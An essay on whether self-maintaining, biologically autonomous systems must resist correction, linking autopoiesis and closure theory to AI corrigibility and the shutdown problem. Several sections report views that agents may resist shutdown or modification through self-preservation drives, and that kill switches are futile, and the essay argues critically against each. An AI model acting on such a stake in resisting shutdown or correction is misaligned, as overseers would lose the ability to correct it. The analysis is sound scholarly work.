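# Biological autonomy and corrigibility: whether self-maintaining systems must resist correction

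## What biological autonomy and corrigibility mean

Biological autonomy is the property of a system that produces and maintains the organisation its existence depends on. A bacterium has this property because its parts constantly wear out, and it survives only because its own chemistry replaces them. A parked car lacks it, since the car continues to exist with its engine off. The idea comes from theoretical biology, where the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave it its best-known form in the early 1970s. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since used it to explain what sets organisms apart from other physical things.

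Corrigibility is a term from AI safety. Nate Soares and colleagues gave it its technical meaning in 2015. Roughly, a corrigible system lets the people responsible for it correct it, for instance by switching it off or changing its objective.

If biological autonomy brings with it a goal of survival, and anything with that goal will resist correction, then a machine organised like a living cell would be incorrigible by nature. "Autonomy", "goal" and "resist" each have a weak sense and a strong one, and whether the argument works depends largely on which sense each step uses.

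### A cell that makes itself

A single *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, is swimming in warm, sugary broth. Its membrane, a thin film of fatty molecules, keeps its contents from drifting into the broth and controls what passes in and out. Inside, a network of chemical reactions (its metabolism) breaks down sugar and uses the energy and fragments to build new molecules. Most of those reactions would run far too slowly without enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions.

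A cell's metabolism, membrane and enzymes each exist because of the others. Metabolism supplies the fatty molecules for the membrane and the building blocks for the enzymes. The enzymes make metabolism run at a useful speed. The membrane holds everything close enough together for the reactions to happen.

Maturana and Varela called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components and boundary. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts, and other factories made its walls and robots. The definition has two conditions. The processes must form a self-producing network, which *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) calls the closure condition, and the network must produce its own edge, which the paper calls the boundary condition. The definition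 doesn't require a purpose or the ability to reproduce, so an *E. coli* that can no longer divide is still autopoietic.

### Closure among constraints

Matter and energy constantly pass through the bacterium, so in one sense it is open. In *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025) distinguish a cell's open flow of reactions from the closed pattern of dependence among the structures that channel the flow. The philosophers of biology Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio developed the idea of this closed pattern in 2015 and called it closure of constraints.

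A structure C is a constraint on a process P if, during the time P takes, C changes how P proceeds (causal power) and P leaves unchanged the properties of C that produce this effect (conservation). For example, an enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it catalyzes because it makes the reaction much faster and is itself unchanged afterward.

Over a longer period, the enzyme degrades, and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, make a replacement. On this timescale, the theory calls the enzyme a dependent constraint and the ribosome an enabling one. Montévil and Mossio use this relation to define closure. A set of constraints realises closure if each one depends directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it.

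Their illustration has five constraints, C₁ to C₅, of which C₂, C₃ and C₄ form the closed set. In the bacterium, C₂ could be an enzyme that makes fatty molecules, C₃ the membrane and C₄ a ribosome. The membrane depends on the enzyme for its material. The ribosome depends on the membrane, which keeps in the ingredients from which the cell assembles new ribosomes. The enzyme depends on the ribosome that built it. The chain of dependence from any one of the three therefore leads back to itself.

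The other two constraints lie at the system's boundary. C₅ enables other constraints in the system but does not depend on them, like a glass flask that holds the broth in place but is not repaired by the bacteria. C₁ depends on the system's constraints but does not enable any of them. An example is a fluorescent protein made from a gene that a biologist has added to the cell. The ribosomes make the protein, and it alters the light that falls on it, but nothing in the cell's upkeep relies on it. El-Hani and colleagues point out that this boundary is functional. It is set by where the dependence closes rather than by a physical surface, so a self-maintaining system could in principle have no membrane.

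People often mistake simpler kinds of circularity for closure. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace eight related notions through logic, cybernetics and biology, and complain that writers confuse them with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and self-organisation. A thermostat's sensor and heater, for example, affect each other in a loop, but the loop produces neither of them. Rubin and colleagues also hold that no algorithm can fully capture closure, though a computer can simulate some aspects of it. If they are right, arguments from biological autonomy do not apply to ordinary software. Montévil and Mossio's two clauses leave this question open because they do not specify what the constraints and processes are made of.

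### Precariousness

The bacterium is also precarious, meaning that its parts and processes would decay if its own activity stopped. A drinking glass is fragile but not precarious, because it does not have to do anything to remain a glass.

Precariousness fits badly with the familiar idea that living things aim at stability. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) observes that if stability were the aim, life's ultimate and unattainable goal would be the immortality of non-living matter. By that standard, a pebble would do better than a bacterium. For *E. coli*, survival has to mean that a certain activity continues, even as the matter involved in it keeps changing.

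Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of fragility within the idea: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Their test case is a toy model, Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of squares, each live or dead, that all update together. Under the rule as given in *Biological arrow of time* (2024), a live square with two or three live neighbours survives, any other live square dies, and a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. One pattern that arises is the glider, which has five live squares. As *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) describes, it recurs in the same form after four steps, shifted across the grid. At every step two of its live squares die and two new ones appear. Theorists of life find the glider useful because the pattern lasts while its parts are replaced.

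The names of the three fragilities suggest that systemic fragility concerns the whole, processual fragility concerns the parts, and thermodynamic fragility is the need for a steady supply of energy and material. The glider's systemic fragility shows at the layer of dead squares around it, which *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) treats as its membrane. A stray live square just outside that layer can give a dead square a third live neighbour, which causes a birth in the wrong place, or a fourth, which blocks a birth that the pattern needed. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts the possible intrusions into those that only deflect the glider and those that destroy it. The parts are fragile because a live square on its own has no live neighbours and dies at the next step. Thermodynamic fragility has only a loose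 counterpart, since the board runs without fuel. The closest is the death rule, which clears live squares away at each step, so the glider lasts only as long as new ones appear.

The bacterium literally has all three. An antibiotic can burst it. It replaces its enzymes as they degrade, which doesn't happen to enzymes in a test tube. Without sugar or another energy source, the concentration differences across its membrane run down.

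Beer and Di Paolo add that each kind of fragility depends on which parts of a system are hardwired and which are emergent, and so liable to fall apart without upkeep. In the Game of Life the grid and the rule are hardwired, so a collision can damage only the glider. McShaffrey and colleagues make a related distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic viability. Viability is extrinsic in most cell models, where the modeller assumes that the cell exists and specifies the conditions for its death. One simulation of *E. coli* under antibiotics, for example, counts the cell as dead once a hole in its envelope passes a critical size. Viability is intrinsic when the limits come from the network of processes that keeps regenerating the individual, as they do for a real cell and, in a simpler form, for the glider. An artificial agent that "dies" when a counter reaches zero is precarious only in the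 extrinsic sense, so an experiment with such an agent is weaker evidence than it may appear for the first step of the argument, from autonomy to a goal of survival.

### Adaptivity

Very simple systems can be autopoietic. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* reports that the computer scientist Randall Beer examined three patterns in the Game of Life and found that all three meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions. One was the glider. Another was the block, four live squares in a two-by-two arrangement that never changes because each square has exactly three live neighbours. It is hard to say that a block does better or worse at anything, since it is either there or not.

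In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) set out to solve the problem that autopoiesis is all-or-nothing. A bacterium short of sugar is still fully autopoietic until it falls apart, so autopoiesis alone cannot explain why the shortage is bad for it before then. Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect and counter a drift towards the limits of its viability before it reaches them.

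Viability has a geometrical meaning here, which McShaffrey and colleagues trace to the cybernetician Ross Ashby. The cell's life depends on certain variables, such as its energy supply and internal salt concentration, and each possible state of the cell is a point in a space with one dimension per variable. The points the cell can survive make up the viability region, and the cell dies if it crosses the region's boundary. Some points well inside the region still lead to death, because the cell's own dynamics will carry it from there across the boundary. McShaffrey and colleagues call these states transiently viable, and they call states from which the cell settles into a lasting regime asymptotically viable.

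Let *d* be the distance from the cell's present state to the boundary. An autopoietic system exists as long as *d* is above zero. An adaptive system also registers whether *d* is rising or falling. When *d* is small and falling, the system changes its internal processes or its behaviour to stop the fall.

*E. coli* does something of this kind when it swims. It moves in straight runs broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical, such as a sugar, is rising. It has no map of its surroundings, but responding to these changes over time carries it towards the sugar on average. The glider, by contrast, reacts only to what touches its edge and cannot detect a collision in advance.

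### What makes an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde used these ideas to define when a system acts rather than just having things happen to it. They gave three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

A system is an individual only if it sets the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A bacterium does this by making its membrane and the components inside it. Gas in a jar isn't an individual, because the jar holds it together.

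Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be the source of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, and gave up the idea because of gliding birds, which plainly act while the wind does most of the work. They settled on modulation. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment and Q for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

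dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some p in Q, over a limited time

The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and its environment change each other. The third is asymmetrical because the system alters one of the conditions of the exchange, which the environment typically does not do. For the swimming bacterium, p could be how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, switch direction.

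Normativity requires that the modulation be subject to a standard that comes from the system itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and is the source of the tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it is subject to no norm. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth is good by the kitten's own standards, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims in response to the state of its own metabolism meets all three conditions.

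This literature would call the standard involved constitutive, meaning that what is good or bad for a system follows from what it needs to exist, whether or not the system represents or pursues that standard. Sugar is good for *E. coli* and a hole in its wall is bad, regardless of what any observer decides. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

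Jonas's word "goal" implies more than the formal definition of agency given by Barandiaran and colleagues. They define an agent as an autonomous system that adaptively modulates its coupling with the environment, where "adaptively" means only that the change contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up the system. That condition describes an effect. A goal, in the sense that matters for corrigibility, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about and that the system pursues by varying its means. The bacterium's climb towards sugar may well qualify, since it tries one direction after another until the concentration rises. Showing that the behaviour is also organised around survival as such takes further evidence. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say they will use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably because, in minimal cases, both capture a condition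 that a process must achieve. This does little harm when defining agency, but an argument about shutdown that did the same would assume its first step without arguing for it.

They also hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow for autonomous organisation in patterns of brain activity, sensorimotor loops and social habits. Such a system might maintain a habit, which is different from keeping a body alive.

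### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues described corrigibility both broadly and for one formal case. In the broad version, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) partly restates, a corrigible agent does not deceive the people in charge of it, and it preserves safety measures such as shutdown buttons and tends to repair them if they break. The formal case is an agent with a single shutdown button, one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down. (A utility function assigns a score to each possible course of events, and the agent acts to make the score high.) *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *Human Control* (2023) between them give five conditions:

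1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get it pressed.
4. It creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal objective.

The third condition rules out an agent that provokes its operators into shutting it down because it finds shutdown more rewarding than working. The fifth is needed because an object that does nothing, such as a brick, would satisfy most of the others.

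Later writers have shortened the list. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reduces the shutdown problem to two demands, that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and that it try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing the pressing, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage its own shutdown. It also limits the demands to specified circumstances. All three versions require the agent to accept shutdown and not try to prevent it. If we extend these demands to correction in general and keep the ban on causing it, which Soares and colleagues and Thornley share, corrigibility is the disposition to accept or assist correction by those entitled to give it, without trying to prevent or provoke it.

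Corrigibility is a disposition, so it differs from weakness. *E. coli* cannot stop a microbiologist from adding ampicillin, an antibiotic that disrupts the building of its cell wall. This makes the bacterium easy to kill, but we can't infer from it whether the bacterium is corrigible. Resistance, in the sense that concerns AI safety, is behaviour organised to prevent, evade or undo a correction. Some strains carry an enzyme that breaks ampicillin down, and doctors call them resistant, but an enzyme that happens to destroy a drug is at best a very weak example of resistance in the AI safety sense.

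*Absolutist AI* (2023) gives two examples of correction, shutting a system down and altering its objective function. Here too, it helps to separate different kinds, of which there are four.

| Correction | In the bacterium | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Killing it with ampicillin, or freezing it for later use | Shutting it down, for an hour or for good |
| Redirecting | Moving the sugar to the other side of the dish | Giving it a new instruction in the middle of a task |
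| Changing goals | Altering its receptors so that it swims towards a different chemical | Rewriting its objective |
| Altering internal organisation | Deleting a gene or adding one | Replacing its components, or editing the weights of its network |

These corrections affect survival in very different ways. Redirecting a bacterium uses responses it already has and leaves its closed set of constraints intact. Changing its goals may be harmless, or may send it away from its food. Altering its internal organisation changes what an autonomous system maintains, though some alterations are repairs. Stopping a system can mean pausing it or destroying it. A computer resumes unchanged after a pause, but a precarious system usually does not, although laboratories can revive *E. coli* that has been frozen for years. A goal of survival therefore gives a system reason to resist only those corrections that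 endanger its survival.

### The argument in two steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs:

1. A system with biological autonomy has a goal of survival.
2. A system with a goal of survival resists correction.
3. Therefore a system with biological autonomy resists correction.

The argument is valid if "a goal of survival" means the same thing in both premises. If it means only that survival is good for the system, as a constitutive norm, premise 1 is close to true by definition, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, since a system does nothing to secure many of the things that are good for it. If it means an outcome that the system pursues by varying its means, premise 2 becomes more plausible, but premise 1 needs evidence.

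Both premises have appeared in print. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, refer to "the organism's goal of keeping itself alive" and tie it to precariousness and closure. They doubt that machines could ever have this kind of agency, so on their view premise 1 holds for cells but does not apply to AI. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, also identifies the most basic agent as a protocell, a simple precursor of the cell, that interacts with its surroundings "in order to stay alive". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a version of premise 2, stating that agents may by default resist shutdown and modification because of self-preservation drives. This is weaker than the claim that self-maintaining machines must resist correction, so it supports only a weaker conclusion.

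There are four main positions on the argument. The first draws on Varela, who contrasted autonomy with control. People who take the contrast strictly hold that nobody can control a living, autonomous system from outside, so they accept the conclusion and can reach it without premise 2. A second group rejects premise 1 because they think self-maintenance sets standards for a cell but does not give it a goal. A third group expects vulnerable agents to be easier to correct. They can grant that such agents want to survive, but they deny premise 2. The fourth position, common in AI safety, is that resistance comes from pursuing goals of almost any kind. It includes the shutdown theorems, which are formal results on when an agent has reason to interfere with its off switch. An agent that cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off would have a reason to resist, even if it pursues survival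 only as a means and is neither alive nor self-maintaining. People who hold this position can accept premise 2, but they consider premise 1 irrelevant.

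## The view that a living, autonomous system cannot be controlled from outside

The belief that nobody can correct a living system from outside can rest on either of two arguments, which are easy to confuse. Varela's causal argument is that the effect of an outside event on an autonomous system depends on how the system is organised. If it works, it shows directly that such a system resists correction, with no premise about goals. The motivational argument, which the biologist Johannes Jaeger has defended, is that an organism's main goal is to stay alive. This argument supports the step from autonomy to a goal of survival.

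### Triggering and instructing

The contrast between autonomy and control runs through Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), which MIT Press reissued in 2025. Whitaker (2003) collects the main passages in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*. Varela glosses autonomy as "self-law" and control as "external law". A cash machine is a controlled system. Its designers decide what counts as an input and what output should follow, so the machine makes an error if it dispenses the wrong amount. For a living cell, Varela replaces input and output with perturbation, an outside event that triggers a change in the system, and compensation, a change that maintains the system's organisation. He compares dealing with such a system to a conversation, in which a bad outcome is a misunderstanding rather than an error.

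In the key passage, Varela writes that when two organisms interact, what each one does is "internally determined by the structure of the behaving organism only". To the other organism, that behavior is just "a source of compensable deformations".

When a biologist adds lactose, the sugar in milk, to a flask of *E. coli* that has run out of glucose, ordinary cells start making the enzymes that digest lactose. Mutants without the genes for those enzymes don't, even when they are given the same lactose. The lactose triggers the response, but the cell's own organisation determines what the response is. If all outside influence works this way, an operator can only disturb an autonomous system and cannot directly put a new behaviour into it, because the system's own organisation determines how it responds.

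This claim about how influence works becomes a claim about resistance when combined with Maturana and Varela's early definition of autonomy, which Whitaker also quotes. On that definition, a living system subordinates all its changes to maintaining its organisation, and does so through "the active compensation of deformations". If every correction is a deformation, and the system compensates for every deformation, it will undo every correction.

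Cells do sometimes resist outside control. When someone adds salt to the broth in which a bacterium is growing, water leaves the cell and it begins to shrink. The cell then takes up potassium and other dissolved substances until water flows back in. This response would thwart an attempt to keep the cell shrunken, and it does not require the cell to have a goal of survival.

### Why indirect correction can still work

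The causal argument applies equally to systems that people can control. Pressing a key on a pocket calculator also only triggers a change, and the circuits determine which one. In the notation used earlier for agency, the system changes according to dS/dt = F(S, E), where S is its state and E the state of its surroundings. Varela argues that F belongs to the system. But to control the system, an operator has to find a course of E that takes S to the desired state. Whether such a course exists depends on what F is like, which we can't determine just from the fact that F belongs to the system. For example, a biologist who knows which genes the cells carry can use lactose to turn the enzymes on whenever they are useful.

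Varela's argument also does not distinguish corrections that a system accepts from those it refuses. Whether a patient takes a doctor's advice or ignores it, the patient's own understanding and habits determine the response. The argument therefore shows that correction is indirect, but does not establish how often it fails.

Varela could reply that a cell differs from a calculator because it continually remakes the structure that gives it its F. This difference is real and makes correction harder, because the operator has to know the system well and an intervention that worked once may later have a different effect. But the changes a system makes to itself may also make it easier to correct.

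Ampicillin shows that an indirect influence can be a lethal correction because it works through the cell's own organisation. The drug blocks wall-building and mainly kills growing bacteria, which keep cutting open their old walls to insert new material. When the drug blocks wall-building, this cutting helps to burst the cell.

Compensation is a better basis for a claim about resistance, but it protects a system less than the argument requires. The bacterium in salty broth regains its volume, but its chemical composition stays different while the salt is there. Maturana and Varela themselves use the term coupling for interactions in which systems modify each other "without loss of identity". A system can therefore keep its organisation and still carry lasting effects of what others have done to it. Redirecting a system, and often changing its goals, may leave it nothing to compensate for.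 A disturbance can also stop a system if it is too large for the system to compensate for.

The argument is strongest for changes to a system's internal organisation. Many bacteria have enzymes that cut up foreign DNA, which can stop a biologist from adding a gene. This is close to real resistance, at least in its effects. Laboratories get round it by using strains without the enzymes, and those strains produce and maintain themselves as well as any others. So the resistance comes from a particular mechanism that only some autonomous systems have.

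Varela thought that a system could be described as both autonomous and controlled. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, he calls the two kinds of description complementary and says that the choice between them depends on what the observer needs. In *The Creative Circle*, he calls control the "conceptual counterpart" of autonomy and finds neither more mysterious than the other. He also accepts that a self-producing system can be part of a larger system that makes something else. For example, drug companies grow *E. coli* carrying a human gene in tanks to harvest insulin. A biologist can describe each bacterium as a cell maintaining itself, and an engineer can describe it as a component with inputs and an output. Both descriptions are correct, and the engineer's is the useful one for making insulin.

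### From causes to motives

The early theory of autopoiesis does not support the claim that a cell resists outside control because it *wants* to keep its organisation. Whitaker explains that Maturana and Varela ascribe purposes to machines that make something other than themselves, because an observer can say what the machine is for, but not to autopoietic systems. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, make a related point about later writers in this tradition, who treat an organism as having something at stake in its own existence. They argue that this view does not follow from the account of how organisms and environments affect each other, which the later writers share with the original theory. Anyone who claims that living systems have a motive to resist has to argue for it separately.

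Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, offers such an argument, although his target is the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and not corrigibility. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An organism makes and maintains itself, and it has to keep working at this because it would otherwise fall apart.
2. Its primary goal is therefore to go on existing. Nobody outside gave it this goal.
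3. The precariousness of its life motivates what it does. Acting in its surroundings to serve its own goals is what Jaeger calls natural agency.
4. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and objective from people, and it does no work to keep itself in existence. It has no drive towards self-preservation.
5. An algorithm therefore has no natural agency. Since general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, it has no general intelligence either.

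Agency in Jaeger's sense does not require thought or intention. The organism needs some internal process that anticipates the results of its actions, but this can be as simple as the chemistry by which a bacterium tells food from poison. Such anticipation lets organisms act on their own behalf and, Jaeger adds, refuse to act.

The contrast in the fourth step matters for shutdown. People can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting how well it performs. A cell must keep using energy to remain a cell, which Jaeger, following Jonas, calls its "thermodynamic predicament". If a program loses nothing by being stopped and restarted, it does not have the cell's reason to avoid being stopped.

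Jaeger grants that a computer can simulate self-production. He objects that the simulated organism would run on hardware it had not made, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read and copy those genes. To overcome this, an algorithm would have to build its own hardware to its own specifications. That would require an architecture for intrinsic goals that nobody knows how to design, a form of computing without a strict split between hardware and software, and materials much more flexible than today's. Jaeger expects AGI, if it ever arrives, to come from a biological laboratory.

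The fifth step's link between self-preservation and intelligence has become much less plausible, because AI systems have grown far more capable since 2023 without acquiring anything like a metabolism. But Jaeger could be wrong about that link and still be right about organisms, and the second step is the one that matters for corrigibility.

### Staying alive and aiming to stay alive

Jaeger supports the second step by observing that continuing to exist is what an organism does naturally and that "nobody told it to do so". This shows where the activity comes from, but it does not by itself show that survival is a goal, since the Earth also keeps orbiting the Sun without being told to and has no goal of doing so.

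An organism has to work to persist and a planet does not, but a candle flame also does something like work, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Jaeger counts flames and hurricanes as non-living because, unlike cells, they do not build the constraints that channel their own energy. This separates cells from flames well, but it is a difference in how they persist. To say that cells have goals and flames do not, we would need a difference in what their behaviour aims at.

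One of Jaeger's examples is a bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient. It varies its means, as a system with a goal must, but it is less clear what outcome it is pursuing. *E. coli* also swims towards certain chemicals that fit its receptors for food but that it cannot use, which suggests that its behaviour is organised around the signal from the receptors. In most places where bacteria live, following that signal helps to keep them alive, and natural selection can explain why. This evidence fits the view of the first premise's critics that survival is good for the bacterium but is not something it aims at.

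Jaeger's case is stronger for larger animals, since an antelope will run, hide or fight to avoid being eaten. But such animals have nervous systems and a long history of selection for escaping predators, so their behavior can't show that self-production alone supplies the goal.

In a footnote, Jaeger addresses the awkward cases in which organisms sacrifice themselves. He explains most of them by inclusive fitness, the idea that natural selection can favour a trait that harms its bearer if it helps relatives who share the bearer's genes. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, for example, but the sting protects the colony. Jaeger says inclusive fitness does not explain human suicide, but he argues that even then it takes considerable effort to overcome "the innate survival instinct".

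The footnote weakens Jaeger's argument more than Jaeger seems to notice. A bee that dies defending its hive makes and maintains itself in the same way as any other bee, so it should not behave like this if self-maintenance led to a goal of survival that overrides all others. Jaeger explains the behaviour by the bee's evolutionary history, so what a self-maintaining system will give up its life for depends on how it came about as well as on how it is organised. The cells in our bodies that dismantle themselves on a signal are another example. A self-maintaining machine would have a different history from either. People might breed or train it to accept being switched off, and Jaeger's argument does not show that they would fail.

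The remark about suicide has a similar consequence. An instinct that a person can overcome with effort is a powerful motive, but other motives sometimes outweigh it. This is enough to support the claim that self-maintaining systems will *tend* to resist being destroyed, which is plausible for animals, but it does not establish that they must.

### What people have concluded about safety

People who start from the same biology have drawn opposite lessons about AI. Jaeger thinks an autonomous AGI "running free" is extremely unlikely and that we should worry about the harm done by narrow AI tools. Soto and Sonnenschein similarly argue that when a machine appears to show agency, the agency really belongs to the people who made it.

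In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, published in the same special issue of the journal *Organisms*, Hossaini (2025) draws a warning from the biology. He agrees that intelligence alone does not motivate anything and that only living things have so far shown free agency. He therefore thinks the AI safety debate has focused on the wrong event. In his view, the nearer danger is a machine that captures energy from its environment, produces its own parts and reproduces. Such machines, which he calls "biodigital agents", would not have to be clever. One of his examples is a crude robot from 1998 with a simple neural network, which learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini argues that if a machine like that could also make its own replacements, it could spread and do harm as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

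Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would limit machines' ability to gather energy directly from their surroundings. He also proposes auditing the energy use of digital systems for anomalies, in case agency has already emerged on the internet, and preparing containment methods based on epidemiology. He concedes that nobody yet has a framework for judging whether machines could evolve in this way.

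Zebra mussels are a useful comparison, but they illustrate a different problem from incorrigibility. They are hard to get rid of because there are so many of them and they don't depend on anyone for food. A mussel does nothing to evade or undo a correction. Hossaini's account of survival also leaves room for compliance, since he says the imperative to survive produces "hostility, docility and other behaviors". If docility can serve survival, a goal of survival does not by itself lead to resistance, which counts against the second step of the argument.

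Hossaini's energy standard makes sense as a way of keeping the ability to cut a system's power, but it is less convincing as a test for biological agency. He equates seeking energy from the environment with autocatalysis, which he elsewhere describes as a system producing its own compounds or replacements. A solar-powered calculator takes energy from its surroundings but makes none of its own parts. A self-producing program that ran on mains electricity would pass the standard, and only the audits might detect it.

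In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) expects living, autonomous machines to be built and doubts that anyone will fully control them. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost any situation. Such an agent needs autonomy, creativity, its own motivation and lifelong learning. Minai argues that these qualities trade off against the qualities that would make it safe, such as obedience and honesty, because an agent that can form its own plans can also deceive and disobey. He concludes that the most we can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He compares this with what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

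Minai treats self-preservation as the most notable of an agent's "primal drives", from which more specific drives such as risk avoidance and dominance-seeking develop. He argues that an agent without such drives could not succeed in a dangerous, changing world. Because this argument rests on the drives' usefulness, it would apply to any agent with work to do in such a world, whether or not it produced its own parts. It therefore gives little support to the claim that biological autonomy implies a goal of survival.

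Minai also says that kill switches would be "both counterproductive and futile". His case for futility is fairly clear. He imagines millions or billions of small, independent agents that keep learning after they leave the factory, so no initial setting guarantees what they will do later. He does not explain why a switch would be counterproductive. He may think it would give an agent with a drive to preserve itself a reason to treat its operators as a threat, but that would assume the second step of the argument without giving evidence for it.

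Minai's practical advice, however, is to make agents more like animals in their architecture and drives, partly because people and agents would then understand each other better, which he expects to make corrigibility more likely. He would teach them values in stages from the beginning, as people do with children, instead of training a capable system first and correcting it afterwards. One of his examples is house-training a dog or a cat while it is young. In this example, the dog learns to accept a good deal of correction despite its drive to preserve itself. He doubts that this would last if agents became much more intelligent than their trainers, since chimpanzees cannot constrain the attitudes of humans. But that concern is about intelligence, and it applies equally to a machine that does nothing to maintain itself.

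## The view that self-maintenance sets standards without supplying a goal

Lemons were good for a sailor with scurvy, who needed vitamin C, even if the sailor didn't want them and nobody yet knew about vitamins. What is good for a system depends on what it needs to go on existing, not on what it pursues, which depends on how its behaviour works.

People who reject the first premise think the same distinction applies to all living things. They accept that self-maintenance gives a system constitutive norms, so that sugar really is good for a bacterium, but they deny that the bacterium must therefore be pursuing its own survival. Jaeger assumes the opposite in calling staying alive an organism's primary goal. Maturana and Varela held the strongest version of the view, ascribing no purposes to autopoietic systems. A milder version allows that organisms have goals but says we have to discover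 them by studying behaviour. On either version, autonomy does not imply a goal of survival.

### What closure and regulation add to a flame

Like the candle flame described earlier, a hurricane helps keep itself going. It draws in the warm, moist air that powers it. Neither has to pursue anything to do this. Oxygen is good for the flame in the sense that the flame would go out without it, but a flame under a glass does nothing to find more.

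In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that a cell has a goal, its own existence, because it has closure of constraints. They hold that a circular process alone is not enough for purpose. In the water cycle, for example, water moves from rain to rivers to the sea, then evaporates and forms clouds. But the slope of the ground determines where a river runs, and the cycle would exist even if rivers never reshaped their beds.

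Their "goal" is weaker than the one the argument needs, although this sounds like the first premise. They identify it with the conditions that the cell's activity helps to maintain, so a cell would have this goal even if its behaviour did not vary to secure it. They also concede that flames and hurricanes would have a minimal kind of purpose if they turned out to constrain themselves, which is disputed. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a related objection, that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a chemical promotes its own production, also fit what these theories say about organisms.

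Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, accepts that closure alone was not a sufficient basis for purpose and adds regulation. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, describe regulation as second-order control, in which a specialised part of the cell adjusts what other parts do without belonging to the network that makes the cell's components. Their example is the system that steers a swimming bacterium. Receptors on the cell's surface control whether a protein called CheY carries a phosphate group. When CheY carries one, it binds to the motors that turn the flagella and makes the cell tumble. In the classical account, metabolism builds and powers this machinery but does not direct the cell's movement.

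A flame has no such regulation, so Bich concludes that flames and hurricanes have no purposes. Regulation brings a cell closer to having a goal because it lets the cell act differently in different conditions. But if regulation runs separately from metabolism, it could direct the cell towards something other than what the cell needs.

### A protocell that follows its norms blindly

To study how a system's needs relate to its behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, simulated a very simple protocell. Its metabolism has two ingredients. A stands for all the chemicals in the cell's self-producing network, and F stands for food. Two units of A combine with one of F to make three of A. This reaction can also run backwards, and A decays all the time. With the constants they chose, the concentration of A changes at the rate

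d[A]/dt = 0.5[F][A]² − 0.075[A]³ − [A]

The three terms are growth, the backward reaction and decay.

Suppose the food concentration stays at 1.4. The rate is then zero when [A] is 0, about 1.76 or about 7.57. If [A] starts above 1.76, it settles at 7.57 and the cell lives. If it starts below 1.76, decay outpaces growth and the cell dies. When food stays below about 1.09, [A] falls to zero from any starting point.

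Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the living states into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if conditions stay as they are. In the precarious region, it will die unless food increases. In the terminal region, food cannot increase fast enough to save it. The reactions themselves determine the line between the viable and precarious regions, so the cell's viability is intrinsic in the sense introduced earlier.

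The model also gives the norm a size. For each precarious state, the "normative field" is the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to viability in time. Setting the rate of change to zero gives a rough idea of how demanding the norm is:

[F] = (1 + 0.075[A]²) / (0.5[A])

A cell with [A] at 3 needs a food concentration of about 1.12 to hold steady, and a cell with [A] at 1.5 needs about 1.56. A cell needs more food to recover as it weakens.

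So far the cell has norms but no behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert then let it swim in a dish where food is most concentrated at the centre. It steers by runs and tumbles, as *E. coli* does, and senses the food with some random error. They count behaviour as norm-following if its effect on the food supply correlates positively with the normative field.

Three cells started at different distances from the centre. The one farthest out eventually moved up the gradient, as the norm required, but too slowly, and it died. Another began in the precarious region, turned the wrong way for a while, reached safety, left it again and came back. It survived despite breaking the norm twice. Following the norm therefore does not guarantee survival, nor is it strictly necessary at every moment.

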